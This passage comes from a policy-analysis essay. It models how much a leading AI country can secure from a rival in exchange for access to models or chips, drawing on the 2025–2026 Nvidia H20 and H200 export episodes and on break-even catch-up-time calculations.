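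Events in November 2026 give a rough test of how much distillation helps rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic had made their models harder to distil, and Z.ai missed its November target for GLM-5.5. One of The Business Times' sources blamed the safeguards for part of the delay, which suggests that distillation had been helping Z.ai. However, the delay was only a few weeks at one company, and Constantin reports that Moonshot, which the safeguards had also slowed, began distilling Google's and Meta's models instead. A leading country that wants to stop distillation has to get all its companies to protect their models, because rivals can distil whichever good model is least protected.

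It is less clear whether a leader can control which skills leak. On the British and American institutes' browser test, Kimi K3 scored 32% overall and the leading American models 76%. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this is because American models refuse advanced requests for cyber attacks, so their answers contain little for a student model to copy. The scores also fit a simpler explanation, that Kimi's developer, Moonshot, is further behind in this field. Anthropic also found in experiments that distillation can help a model gain dangerous biological or cyber skills even when the copied exchanges hardly touch on those subjects. A filtered model may therefore be unsafe to share with a competitor.

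The evidence supports a moderate effect. The two months in the example are an unconfirmed guess, and may be too many for a close rival, which has little left to copy.

The rival could also get much of the gain without a deal, so that part belongs in its fall-back. Companies that can extract millions of answers through fake accounts don't need an agreement to start distilling. Official access is worth only what it adds to this, such as reliability, lower cost and perhaps permission. Better safeguards therefore raise the value of official access by lengthening the rival's catch-up time without a deal. They also increase how much more the rival would learn with a deal, unless the terms forbid distilling and the leader can enforce them.

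### A checklist for adjusting the delay value

The steps below start from the delay value and apply the corrections in an order that avoids double counting. The figures assume monitored access to the leader's model and a catch-up time of seven months.

1. Calculate the delay value for the exact benefit on offer. Here it is 57.
2. Add development costs only if the rival would really close its project. Here it would not, so the figure stays at 57.
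3. Add a security value only if the benefit would still protect the rival after the leader withdrew it, and only for the part of the wait in which the leader could exploit its lead. Monitored access adds nothing.
4. Add the yearly cut-off rate to the discount rate. At 20% the value falls to 54.
5. Ask how much later the rival's own model would arrive if its customers bought from the leader. If seven months became a year, the value would fall to 48. If the government would pay its laboratories to prevent this, subtract the subsidy instead.
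6. Add what the rival would learn from the model beyond what it can already copy. If half of the 16 is new, the value rises to 56. Then add the lost lead to the leader's costs, and use the shorter catch-up time for the next offer.
7. Subtract the cost of the concession, and compare the result with the leader's gain. Inspections at 20 leave the rival with 36. If the leader gains several times as much, expect the rival to ask for more, and perhaps to refuse if it thinks the leader could use the difference against it.

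The corrections nearly cancel out here only because of the numbers chosen. If the rival expected its own model to slip to two years, step 5 would give 26 and step 6 would give 34, leaving only 14 after the inspections. For a close rival, the correction for the effect on its own laboratories is therefore the most worth investigating, and it also has the least evidence.

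## Compare the estimate with the offers of Nvidia chips to China

In 2025 the United States twice allowed Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to sell China a chip that it had previously blocked. Both times the Chinese government held its companies back from buying, although many wanted the chips. China could not yet make anything as good as the second chip, so the delay-value rule suggests that Beijing should have welcomed it.

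### The H20 and the rare earths

Nvidia's H20 was a weakened chip that complied with earlier American export controls. In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a licence for it too, saying it could end up in a Chinese supercomputer. That spring China stopped exporting rare earths, a group of metals that American factories need for cars, weapons and electronics, in retaliation for American tariffs. The two governments held talks in Geneva in May and in London in June. According to *Trump Strikes a Deal to Restore Rare Earths Access*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, President Trump said after the London talks that Beijing had committed to resuming the exports. In mid-July Nvidia announced that the US government had promised it licences to sell the H20 again.

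American officials gave conflicting accounts of whether they had traded access to chips for rare earths. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told senators in June that there was "no quid pro quo in terms of chips for rare earths" (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). A month later, he called the H20 export control "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London" (Export Compliance Daily, *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China*, 2025). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was more explicit, telling Reuters, "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets" (Malay Mail, 2025).

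If it was an exchange, it is hard to say who made the concession. Washington was restoring access to chips that it had cut off three months earlier, and Beijing was doing the same with rare earths. According to Fortune (2025), Chinese pressure probably helped to bring the chips back, which would make this a case of compellence by China. None of these officials mentioned any limit on Chinese AI. At most, restoring H20 sales helped the United States recover a supply of minerals it had been buying before the dispute.

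Bessent also said the United States would license the sales if Huawei and other Chinese manufacturers already had an equivalent chip, and he suggested that they did. Under that test, Washington releases a chip only when China no longer has to wait for an equivalent, so the offer has no delay value left. The test is a sensible way to avoid losing sales for nothing, but Washington can't win a concession by offering a chip on those terms.

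Chinese companies acted as if the H20 were still worth having. Reuters' sources described a scramble to buy it, and it ran Nvidia's software, which most AI developers use. Their government soon turned against it. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reported that regulators summoned Nvidia at the end of July to explain possible "backdoor safety risks" in the chip. *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (Bloomberg, 2025) reported that by mid-August officials had sent notices discouraging companies from using it, especially for government work.

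Lutnick said on television that America should sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology. Tom's Hardware's *China Tells Tech Giants to Halt Nvidia H20 Orders* cites a Financial Times report that the remark intensified Beijing's campaign.

Bloomberg's *Bessent Sees Nvidia, AMD China Agreements as a Model for Others* (2025) reports that the US government allowed the sales on condition that Nvidia and its competitor AMD give it 15% of the revenue. But that payment came from American companies and was not a concession by Beijing.

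### The H200

In December 2025 Trump cleared the sale to China of Nvidia's H200, which had been the most powerful AI chip on the market until Nvidia introduced its Blackwell chips in late 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect in January, limits exports to China to half the number of chips shipped to American customers and forbids them from delaying American orders. An independent American laboratory must test the chips. The buyer must screen the people who use them remotely, and the exporter must list any remote users in China. *BIS Export Policy Shift*, a blog post by the data-centre company Introl, adds that the sales carry a 25% tariff.

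The screening and the list of users are a little like inspections, but they apply to companies, and the rule requires nothing of the Chinese government. The permission followed trade talks, so it may have been part of a wider bargain, but it looks more like an ordinary sale with security conditions, which is not by itself an inducement. Washington also seems to have hurried. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, pressed staff to speed up the approvals, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

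Beijing could have had H200 chips without making any concession on AI, so the offer is a good test of how much it valued them but a poor test of what concessions a benefit can secure.

| | Number of H200 chips |
|---|---|
| American limit for each approved company | 100,000 |
| Total that Beijing might approve, as reported in July 2026 | under 200,000 |
| Delivered to ByteDance and Tencent on the mainland by August | about 10,000 each |
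| Held in Hong Kong in November | about 600,000 |

Beijing let in very few Nvidia H200 chips. The United States approved about ten Chinese buyers, but Nvidia said in May 2026 that it had earned nothing from H200 sales to China and did not know whether Beijing would allow any. In July, Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers if they explained how many they needed and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported the first deliveries in August and said Beijing wanted companies to keep most of the chips outside the mainland.

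The figure of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong comes from AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Nearly all of them must have arrived in less than four months, because Kessler told Congress in mid-July that only a "trivial" number had reached the mainland or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so the chips had already cleared American export controls but still needed Beijing's approval. They are of little use in Hong Kong, which doesn't have the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*.

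### How long China would wait for equal chips

In November 2026 Chinese manufacturers had still not matched the H200, according to AsiaOne. Nvidia had surpassed that chip about two years earlier, so China was more than two years behind in chips, compared with four to nine months in AI models. The catch-up time for an H200 could be shorter than this lag, because the target is an old chip. Nobody quoted in the coverage gives a date for matching it. Shi Shenchang, a Shanghai lawyer who specialises in export controls, told Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, only that domestic chips were unlikely to fill the gap in the near term. In the running example, the chips would be worth 95 if the wait were one year, 181 if two and 259 if three.

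Even if China had a good chip of its own, it would still have to wait until factories could make it in large enough numbers. A single data centre can use more than 400,000 Blackwell chips, more than twice the 200,000 H200s that Beijing was considering. In 2025 Divyansh Kaushik, an AI expert at a Washington advisory firm, thought that a million of the much weaker H20s could greatly narrow or even eliminate the American lead.

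Prices give some idea of the shortage. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. If buyers paid the extra 4 million yuan for every server, the chips in Hong Kong would be worth 300 billion yuan (over $40 billion) more than at the old price. This estimate is too high, because the price would drop if so many chips arrived at once. Still, prices like these make it hard to believe that Beijing kept the chips out because Chinese companies had no use for them.

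#### What laboratories say about losing access

Many Chinese companies got around the shortage by renting computers abroad. The November 2026 licensing rule is meant to stop companies from using foreign data centres to evade the limits on shipping chips, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

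According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule applies once a data centre provides Chinese companies with more computing power than about 570 of the most powerful chips in the January rule, so it covers any large training project. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, in case someone diverts them to China.

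Moonshot expects that its six-month release interval would double without its foreign computers, which is the most direct estimate of how much time computing power saves a Chinese laboratory. Suppose that each new model brings a separate benefit of 100 a year. Without the computers, the next model would come six months late, which loses 46 of benefit in the running example. The second would come a year late and lose 86, and the third would come 18 months late and lose 120. An offer of computing power can therefore be worth much more than an offer of one finished model, because it shortens the wait for every later model too.

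This is probably an upper estimate for China as a whole. The figure describes one company that loses all its foreign computing power. A company that releases models less often may improve them more each time, and China's wait also depends on its fastest laboratory, which may not be Moonshot. Z.ai expects a smaller delay. One of The Business Times' sources said the rule could delay Z.ai's next large model from the end of 2026 to early 2027 or later. Z.ai has meanwhile released GLM-5.4, a smaller model that it says performs as well as models about three or four times its size. If that is right, better design can make up for some of the missing chips.

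### Why Beijing held the chips back

One explanation consistent with the delay rule is that Chinese companies could rent good chips abroad until November 2026, so their fallback was better than Chinese chips alone. Quartz (2026) also describes a dispute over whether Chinese companies had obtained Blackwell chips, which are better than the H200, through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. A company with access to those would have had less reason to want an H200 at home. But this can't be the whole explanation, since the price of H200 servers tripled while the foreign computers were still available.

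The new rule makes it possible to test whether Beijing kept the H200s out mainly because its companies had enough computing power abroad. If so, it should now let in many more of the chips in Hong Kong. If it still refuses, it must have another reason.

The delay rule better explains which purchases Beijing allowed. AsiaOne reports that officials were prepared to allow H200s for training models but wanted companies to use Chinese processors first for running them. Companies also had to explain why a Chinese chip was unsuitable. Chinese chips are presumably furthest behind in training, so Beijing was allowing American chips where the wait for a substitute was longest. The rule doesn't explain the total, because if chips require no concession, even a short wait should make them worth importing.

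#### Protecting the chip industry

Chinese officials worried that large imports of American chips would hinder their long-standing plan to build a domestic chip industry. The analysts in Feng's article therefore see the limited approvals as a way to ease the shortage of chips for AI training while giving Chinese chipmakers time to improve.

Imported chips could slow China's own chipmakers, just as an offered AI benefit could slow a rival's own AI laboratories. Suppose China would match the H200 in two years without large imports, but in three with them, because they would take sales from its chipmakers. With a 20% yearly risk of a cut-off, the imports would be worth 120 instead of 181, which is still a good reason to accept them. Refusal would be the better choice only if Beijing expected the supply to last less than about ten months on average.

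That is a short time, but American policy has been changing almost as fast. Washington blocked H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. In May 2025 it said it would not enforce a rule on chip exports to third countries, and 18 months later it imposed new licence requirements on five of them. A Chinese official could reasonably have expected the H200 permission to last less than a year.

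However, fear of a cut-off alone would be a reason to import the chips quickly, because chips in a Chinese data centre, unlike rented computers, would keep working after the US ended sales. The calculation above ignores this, so it makes refusal look more reasonable than it was. The exception is a chip that the seller could disable remotely. Chinese regulators raised this worry about the H20, but it can't explain why Beijing would trust the H200 for training its best models and not for running them.

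The explanation that Beijing is protecting its chipmakers fits most of the evidence, provided that it values them for more than the waiting time they save. It may want them for military reasons or as insurance against much broader sanctions, and the formula includes neither benefit. However, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker Nvidia product, with a combined list price above $35 billion. If Beijing lets all of those in, it is not protecting its chipmakers very strictly.

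#### Holding out for a better offer

Beijing may also have refused the chips to look less dependent than it was. The order of events fits this, since the United States offered the H200 about four months after China began discouraging purchases of the H20. But Trump might have cleared the H200 whatever Beijing did, since Nvidia also wanted to sell better chips to China. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had been warning that the company could lose its leading position to Huawei if it could not sell there.

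The policy would have been a harmful way to bluff, because it left Chinese laboratories short of computing power for months, and the United States could see the rising prices. Beijing also relaxed its position in July when demand for chips rose, without any obvious American concession. A government that was only bargaining would have had more reason to hold out.

#### Companies want the chips and the government decides

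A Chinese AI company that buys H200s gets the whole benefit of training its models sooner, while other companies bear most of the damage to China's chip industry. The Chinese government has to consider both, so the offer can be worth almost nothing to it even when a company like Alibaba values the chips highly. Because only the government can agree to inspections or limits on AI, an American negotiator who estimated b from the prices that Chinese companies pay would expect far too large a concession.

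The companies still have some influence. Their demand for chips seems to have helped bring about the July approvals, so an offer they want may slowly become more attractive to their government. But the approvals covered a small fraction of what Washington had allowed.

### Do export controls make later offers more valuable?

An offer of Nvidia chips has value because export controls make China wait for them. If China could already buy H200s freely, the offer would be worth nothing. The tripled server prices and Moonshot's estimate both suggest that the controls have caused such a wait, at least for now.

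Chip controls can also raise the value of access to the leader's model. Suppose a shortage of computing power halves the rival's pace for a year while the leader keeps its own. A seven-month lag would grow to 13 months, and if the rival then returned to its old pace, an offer of the leader's model would be worth 103 instead of 57. Copying would offset some of this increase, because a wider gap leaves more to copy. Ahmed's warning that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind implies a smaller effect, with the offer worth 72 at a nine-month lag.

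Bessent and Huang have argued that withholding chips from China works against the United States in the long run, because customers who can't buy American chips buy Huawei's instead. Those sales give Chinese chipmakers the revenue and experience they need to catch up. The Straits Times has reported that DeepSeek is developing its own chip. If Bessent and Huang are right, each year of export controls shortens the time any later offer will be worth something.

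Both effects can be real, and the timing of the leader's offer matters. Suppose that China would need four years to match the chip if it could buy American ones, and three years if it could not. After a year of controls, its remaining wait is two years and the chips are worth 181. Without the extra effort that the controls provoked, the wait would have been three years and the chips worth 259. That extra effort has therefore reduced the value of the offer by 78, but without the controls the leader would have had nothing to offer. If the leader waits three years before making its offer, the chips are worth nothing.

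Lutnick's remark about addiction suggests a different strategy, in which the leader sells first and then gains influence from being able to stop, as Hirschman described. Beijing's rationing has largely blocked this strategy, because China can't come to depend on chips that it leaves in Hong Kong. The rationing also weakens Bessent's argument, because Beijing kept protecting its chipmakers after Washington had opened the market. Selling chips to China may therefore do little to slow Huawei now. The 2022 controls may have convinced Beijing to protect its chipmakers so firmly, but this is hard to check because there is no comparable country without controls.

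Relief from a control can also be a benefit. In November 2025 the United States suspended for one year a rule that had extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. Here the United States did get a specific concession in return. China agreed to issue general licences for exports of rare earths and several other materials, which, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, effectively removed some controls dating from 2023. Like the launch permission that Russia received in 1993, the suspension doesn't lose value as China catches up technically, unless Chinese companies stop needing American goods altogether.

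Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, warned after the H20 decision that if Washington was willing to bargain away its export controls, American allies would wonder why they should restrict their own sales of chip-making equipment. If those allies resumed their sales, China could build its own chips sooner, and the next American offer would be worth less.

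## Find the shortest catch-up time at which an offer still buys the concession

As a rival gets closer to catching up, an offer saves it less delay, but the rival may still lose as much by making the concession. The *break-even catch-up time*, T\*, is the catch-up time at which the delay value equals the rival's loss from the concession. If the rival expects to catch up sooner than T\*, it should refuse the offer.

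### The break-even formula

Suppose the concession continues after the rival has caught up, as permanent inspections would. Let C be the present value of the concession's total cost to the rival. The delay-value formula then gives T\* in three steps.

1. Set the delay value equal to the cost: (b/r)(1 − e^(−rT\*)) = C.
2. Rearrange: e^(−rT\*) = 1 − rC/b.
3. Take logarithms: T\* = −(1/r) ln(1 − rC/b).

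In the running example, b is $100 billion a year and r is 10%. For a concession costing $50 billion, T\* is −10 × ln(0.95), which is 0.51 years or 6.2 months.

At T\* the rival gains nothing by signing. Bargaining theory suggests it would hold out for roughly half of the delay value, and the last column below shows how long the catch-up time must be if it gets that much.

| Cost of the concession ($ billion) | Break-even catch-up time | Time needed if the rival keeps half the delay value |
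|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3.0 months | 6.2 months |
| 50 | 6.2 months | 12.6 months |
| 100 | 12.6 months | 2.2 years |
| 300 | 3.6 years | 9.2 years |

When a concession's cost is low, T\* is close to that cost divided by the yearly benefit. At higher costs, T\* is longer than this ratio because the rival discounts the benefit from later years. If a concession costs 1,000 or more, no catch-up time is long enough, since the benefit would be worth only 1,000 even if the rival never caught up.

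A negotiator who already has an estimate of the catch-up time can use the formula in the other direction.

| Catch-up time | Most the rival would give up, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 4 months | 33 |
| 7 months | 57 |
| 8 months | 64 |
| 12 months | 95 |

If China is four to nine months from matching the best American model on public sale, the offer can buy a concession costing 25 but not one costing 100. Whether it can buy one costing 50 depends on where in that range the catch-up time falls, so a better estimate would be worth getting for that concession.

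The discount rate has little effect on T\* if the rival bears the cost at once, but a large effect if the cost continues every year.

| Concession | T\* at r = 5% | At r = 10% | At r = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 at once | 6.1 months | 6.2 months | 6.3 months |
| 5 a year for ever | 12.3 months | 6.2 months | 3.1 months |
| 300 at once | 3.3 years | 3.6 years | 4.6 years |

A permanent burden of 5 a year has a present value of 100 to a rival that discounts the future at 5% a year, but only 25 to one that discounts it at 20%. A few months' head start is worth about the same to both. A patient government is therefore less likely to accept permanent inspections in exchange for a short head start. Russia accepted export limits in 1993 during a deep economic crisis, when it presumably cared more than usual about immediate benefits.

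The size of the benefit matters just as much. For a concession that costs 50 up front, T\* is 12.6 months if the benefit is 50 a year, 3.0 months if it is 200, and about 18 days if it is 1,000. The rival's own progress can also reduce the benefit before it catches up. Inspections costing 20 have a break-even time of 2.4 months if the rival's own work yields nothing until it catches up. If its models instead improve steadily, as in the earlier example where the benefit from the best model doubles every year, access to one model covers the cost of the inspections only if the rival is at least ten months behind.

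Uncertainty about the catch-up date changes the break-even time less. If the rival has the same chance of catching up every month, the break-even average wait is C/(b − rC). This gives 6.3 months for a concession of 50, compared with 6.2 when the date is known, and 4.3 years for a concession of 300, compared with 3.6.

### Price the demand

C is the cost to the rival's government, which may differ greatly from the cost to its companies or the value to the leader. The figures below are illustrations, but they show which features of a demand raise C.

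Exchanging information about safety tests and accidents takes some staff time and may reveal a little about the rival's models. If the rival loses 2 by doing this, the break-even catch-up time is about a week. Almost any useful offer could secure the exchange, and the rival might well agree to it without one.

Inspections are a bigger concession, mainly because of what the inspectors might see. Gan cites Coe and Vaynman's argument that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security, but Gan's model leaves this threat out. If inspectors would see military work in the same data centres, the loss from accepting inspections might be 60 instead of 20, and T\* would rise from 2.4 months to 7.4. A less intrusive method of inspection could then help the deal more than several extra months of lead. *International Security Applications of Flexible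 Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses one possibility, AI chips with a built-in processor that can prove certain facts about how their owner uses them.

A rival loses less by promising to slow down if the offer lets it use the leader's model during the delay. With a catch-up time of seven months, the rival would lose 90 by delaying its own model for a year if it had nothing else to use. If it has the leader's model, it loses from the delay only if its access is cut off, so at a cut-off risk of 20% a year its expected loss is about 17. These figures cover a single model, and the rival would lose more if the slowdown also delayed its later models.

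Ending a frontier programme is a much larger concession because the rival gives up its fall-back, which is worth 943 at a catch-up time of seven months. If the rival can never restart the programme, it has the leader's model only until it is cut off. With a 20% risk of cut-off each year, that access is worth 333, so the rival would be 610 worse off. It should agree only if it would otherwise need at least 11 years to catch up.

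The ability to restart its programme after a cut-off makes a large difference to the rival. If it could rebuild within two years, the agreement would be worth 879 to it and the break-even time would be 15 months. A rival seven months behind would still refuse unless it thought the cut-off risk was below about 4.5% a year, or below 0.6% if it could not restart. After Washington's reversals over the H20, few governments would believe the risk was that low.

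With the same benefit and discount rate, the break-even time for these demands ranges from a week to 11 years, so there is no general threshold below which offers stop working. The break-even time for a single demand also depends on the corrections for distrust and dependence. If the rival expects a cut-off risk of 20% a year, and using the imported model would delay its own by 17 months, the inspections costing 20 need a catch-up time of six months instead of 2.4. If the rival's government sees almost no net benefit in the offer, as Beijing's treatment of the H200 suggests for imported chips, there may be no break-even time T\*.

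### What sharing costs the leader

A leader that shares a model gives up only the exclusivity it would soon lose anyway, as with a patent licence. Suppose exclusive use is worth 60 a year more to the leader than shared use. If the rival would take 12 months to catch up, the leader loses 57 by sharing and the rival gains 95, a net gain of 38. If it would take four months, the leader loses 20 and the rival gains 33, a net gain of 13.

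Without other expenses, a shorter catch-up time would therefore shrink the deal but never end it. But if exclusivity were worth 120 a year to the leader, no price would benefit both sides, whatever the catch-up time.

Fixed costs change this, because the two sides have to negotiate, set up secure access and train inspectors however close the rival is. Fixed costs of 10 would use up the whole net gain at a catch-up time of three months, and fixed costs of 20 would do so at 6.2 months.

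An agreement can still be worth making below the break-even time if the leader values the concession highly. The inspections, for example, cost the rival 20 and are worth 200 to the leader. When the rival is a month from catching up, access is worth only 8 to it, so the offer falls 12 short. The leader could add 12 in cash and still come out far ahead. The agreement fails only if fixed costs use up most of the 180 difference between the inspections' value to the leader and their cost to the rival, or if the leader has nothing else that the rival wants.

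Verification is the cost most likely to do that, because a closer rival requires more of it. In Gan's model of a mutual pause, the amount of monitoring needed is inversely proportional to the time the other side has to respond to a secret advance. At the start of Gan's main example, a 32% chance of catching the follower before it draws level is enough to deter a secret advance.

Gan's model also has a minimum catch-up time, below which monitoring would cost more than the two sides gain from cooperating. The minimum is 6.9 months at the assumed monitoring cost, about 3.5 months at half that cost, and 13.8 months at twice that cost. The follower in the main example starts with a catch-up time of 12 months, so doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the beginning. A follower with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times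 as much monitoring as in the main example. Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so the ratios are more informative than the months.

The same relationship raises the break-even time for an offer. Suppose monitoring is the rival's only cost, and that cost is 10 when the catch-up time is 12 months. If the cost stayed at 10, the offer would cover it down to a catch-up time of 1.2 months. If the cost rises as the catch-up time falls, as in Gan's model, the offer breaks even at 3.8 months. At 4.4 months, the cost is 27 and the delay value is 36. This assumes that a secret programme would take as long to catch up as the rival would without a deal. In practice the times differ, because a pause stops the leader and an offer of access usually doesn't.

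### When the trailing country has to pay

If an agreement limits both countries, the leader gives up its chance of winning the race. The country behind may then have to compensate the leader for joining, whereas usually the leader makes the offer.

Aarne and Petrie analyse this choice with a simple game. An agreement that preserves the present balance of power is worth 1 to each country. Winning an unrestricted race is worth 1.5, and both losing it and a catastrophe that harms both countries are worth 0. A race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. A country that would win with probability p if there were no catastrophe therefore expects 1.5 × 0.9 × p from racing, and prefers to race if p is above 0.74.

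They derive this threshold for a country tempted to break an existing agreement, then apply the same reasoning to joining one. They suggest that, given plausible values, even a leader with an 80% chance of winning might join. With the values above, that leader would not join, because racing is worth 1.08 to it. It would join without payment only if the chance of catastrophe were at least 17%, or if winning were worth less than about 1.39.

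Otherwise the trailing country has to make up the difference, which Aarne and Petrie note it could do by offering concessions. Their numbers imply that the leader needs concessions worth at least 0.08. Racing is worth only 0.27 to the trailing country, so it could concede up to 0.73 and still prefer the agreement. If the two countries divided the total gain equally, as in Nash's solution, the trailing country would concede about 0.4.

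A shorter catch-up time makes access to the leader's model less valuable as an offer, but it also makes the leader more willing to accept limits on itself. If the trailing country draws level and each side has an even chance of winning, racing is worth 0.675 to both, and neither has to compensate the other. A country with a small lead might therefore get more by offering mutual limits than by offering access.

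Aarne and Petrie admit that their game treats defeat by a rival as no better than extinction. If defeat were worth 0.3, the smallest payment would rise from 0.08 to 0.13. The game also takes the chance of winning as given, although two governments would probably disagree about it.

Govind Pimpale, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, expects the leading country to demand much more. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale argues that the leader would base its demands on the power it expects to have later, so they could look out of proportion to a small present gap. The trailing country might have to offer minerals, market access or its claims to resources in space. Pimpale thinks it should usually accept, because the terms would be worse in a few years.

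That advice is sound only if the gap is growing. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) simulated economic competition between a leader and a follower under a wide range of assumptions and found two main outcomes. Either the spread of technology and similar forces wear the lead away, or feedback makes even a modest lead grow into extreme dominance. A seven-month lag could be the start of either outcome. A follower should wait for better terms in the first case, but in the second it does much better by acting while the gap is small.

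The trailing country can also concede by stopping something harmful. Pimpale describes a possible treaty in which the leader slows its AI development and the trailing country stops sabotaging it. Such a treaty works only if the sabotage is doing serious damage, and it rewards the trailing country for having started the sabotage. It is closer to compellence by the weaker side than to an exchange of benefits.

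### How much lead a threat needs

An offer works if getting the benefit sooner is worth more to the rival than the concession. For a threat based on superior AI, a country needs time to build a capability that can do enough harm before the rival catches up. Pimpale estimates that after gaining a sufficient AI lead, a country would need two to five years to become able to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they could retaliate. It would have to deploy satellites to find submarines, more accurate weapons and a large missile defence.

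A rival seven months behind would have equally good AI well before then. The leader could still get inspections costing 20 by offering the rival a model, because that offer needs a lead of 2.4 months. Getting the same inspections by threatening a disarming strike would need a lead at least ten times as long. Pimpale's estimate is for the most extreme threat, in a scenario set in the 2030s, and depends on AI making military research and production much cheaper.

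Others think a much shorter lead could be enough. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" in a rapid intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster. A few months could then separate roughly human-level systems from far superior ones.

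Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether even the winner of an AI race could completely dominate the losers. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, that nuclear deterrence is a key check on what technologically stronger states can impose on others. According to a summary of that interview, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, a first strike that left 5% of Russia's or China's arsenal intact would still expose the United States to enormous damage. This seems a good reason to doubt that a few months' lead would be enough to dominate a nuclear power. Better software can speed up the design of satellites and interceptors, but building and launching them still takes time.

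Smaller threats need much less. A country can stop exports of chips or rare earths at once, as the United States and China did in 2025, no matter who has the better AI models.

#### A threat makes refusal worse

An offer doesn't change the rival's fall-back, which is still the 943 it gets from its own model, but a threat lowers it. Suppose the leader credibly threatens export controls that would lengthen the rival's catch-up time from seven months to 12. Refusing is then worth 905, so the rival would give up about 38 just to avoid the controls. If the leader also offers its model, the most the rival would give up rises from 57 to 95.

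The increase depends on the rival believing that the leader will carry out the threat if the rival refuses, and will not if it complies. It also depends on each side's resolve. In Gan's model, a paused leader deters cheating by threatening to resume its own programme. If a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, the leader would rather stay paused, so the threat is not credible. It becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous.

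A threat can also reduce the value of the offer that comes with it. If the leader threatens to cut off chips, the rival has reason to expect it to cut off model access later. If the rival puts that risk at 20% a year, the combined package is worth 86 instead of 95. The rival may also invest more in its own chips and models, as Europe did with rockets after the dispute over Symphonie, and so shorten the wait that gave the leader its bargaining power.

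#### When a long lead frightens the rival

An offer can buy a concession costing 300 only if the rival's catch-up time is at least 3.6 years. This is within the two to five years that Pimpale thinks a leader would need to build a disarming capability. A rival that far behind may fear the leader enough to try to stop the leader's programme instead of making the concession in return for access.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, give the strongest version of this worry. They assume that the first country to develop superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that its rivals know this. The rivals would then have reason to sabotage or attack the project before it was finished, perhaps with cyber operations or conventional weapons. The leader could avoid this only if it hid its progress, or if its rivals did not understand the stakes or thought they had a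 good chance of winning. That last condition requires a close race, in which an offer of access is worth little.

Spying creates a similar problem for the leader. Katzke and Futerman argue that rivals may keep up with the leader by stealing its research, and may use force if they can't steal it. Better security would therefore raise both the delay value of the leader's offers and the danger of an attack.

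Writers disagree about how likely such an attack is. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* points out that great powers facing such threats have sometimes started preventive wars. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash describe the conditions that make such a war more likely. A RAND paper on the same subject, quoted in the newsletter Import AI, found an attack most likely when leaders expect explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect change to be rapid and the first country's advantage to last. Patell and Guest place Burdette and colleagues among the writers who consider preventive war least likely.

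These conditions concern what a lead would allow a country to do, so a long lead in commercial models need not be alarming. A rival five years behind in a system for designing medicines would probably just want to buy it. The danger is greatest if the leader offers access to a general-purpose system that its own armed forces also use. With such a system, the lead needed to buy a small concession is still much shorter than one that would provoke an attack. A lead of less than three months is enough to buy inspections costing 20, while Pimpale's shortest estimate for a disarming capability is two years. For a concession costing 300, there may be no gap between the two leads, unless the leader can also convince the rival that it is safe.

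## Choose terms that keep their value as the gap closes

If the rival's catch-up time falls below the break-even time, the leader can improve its offer without adding cash. It can shorten the concession, renew the benefit, offer something the rival cannot build, make the offer earlier, or propose a limit that binds both sides. Each of these options fails under different conditions.

### End the concession when the benefit ends

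A break-even time exists because the rival benefits for a few months but may bear the costs for much longer. Suppose instead that inspections cost the rival c a year and end on the day it would have caught up without the deal. The benefit is then worth (b/r)(1 − e^(−rT)) and the inspections cost (c/r)(1 − e^(−rT)). Both contain the same factor for the wait, so the rival gains from the deal whenever b exceeds c, however short the wait is.

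In the table below, the rival loses 5 a year from inspections and the leader gains 20. If the inspections were permanent, the rival would lose 50 in present value and the leader would gain 200.

| Catch-up time | Rival's gain if inspections are permanent | Rival's gain if they end at catch-up | Value to the leader if they end at catch-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 45 | 90 | 19.0 |
| 7 months | 7 | 54 | 11.3 |
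| 4 months | −17 | 31 | 6.6 |
| 1 month | −42 | 8 | 1.7 |

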